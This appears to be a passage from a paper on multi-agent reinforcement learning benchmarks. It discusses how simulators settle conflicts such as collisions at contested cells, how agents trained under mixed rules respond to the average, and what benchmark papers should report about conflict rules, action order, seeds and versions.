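Agents trained across several rules to make them less dependent on any one will learn a response to the average if they cannot tell which rule applies. Suppose half the episodes at the contested cell use mutual blocking and half pick a random winner. A collision is then worth 0 or 0.5, an average of 0.25. This is more than the outside option of 0.2, so the agents go every time. They earn nothing in the episodes with mutual blocking, where agents trained only under that rule would earn 0.2.

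Agents could do better if their observations included the rule, or if they had enough memory to infer it from earlier collisions. They might then learn a suitable response to each rule. This would take more training, and researchers would also have to test the agents under a new rule, because agents that do well under three familiar rules may still do badly under a fourth.

The alternative is to match the simulator to the setting where people will use the agents. Trading programs could train with orders processed by arrival time, and warehouse robots with collisions that stop both machines and delay work or cause damage. This gives the most direct evidence about the intended use. But the designers must know the real rule, including how it settles rare ties, and the evidence becomes weaker if an exchange or warehouse later changes its rule. Results from a matched simulator are also harder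 to compare with those from other benchmarks.

A general benchmark could use one stated rule for its main ranking and test a few others to see whether the ranking holds. A test for a particular use should start with the rule used in that setting and include the changes most likely to happen there.

### What a benchmark paper should report

- The rule for each kind of conflict, including contested cells and items, following, swapping places and simultaneous attacks, and how the program breaks any remaining ties.
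- The order in which the program applies actions, how often it redraws that order, and what agents can observe about it.
- How often conflicts occur, and separate rates for contesting, blocking, attacking and yielding, with attempts distinguished from outcomes.
- The results of swapping labels, changing the rule only in the test, and retraining under at least one other rule.
- The number of training runs under each condition, the variation between them, and which parts of the program the random seed controls.
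- The exact version of the simulator and the learning code, with a record of individual conflicts.
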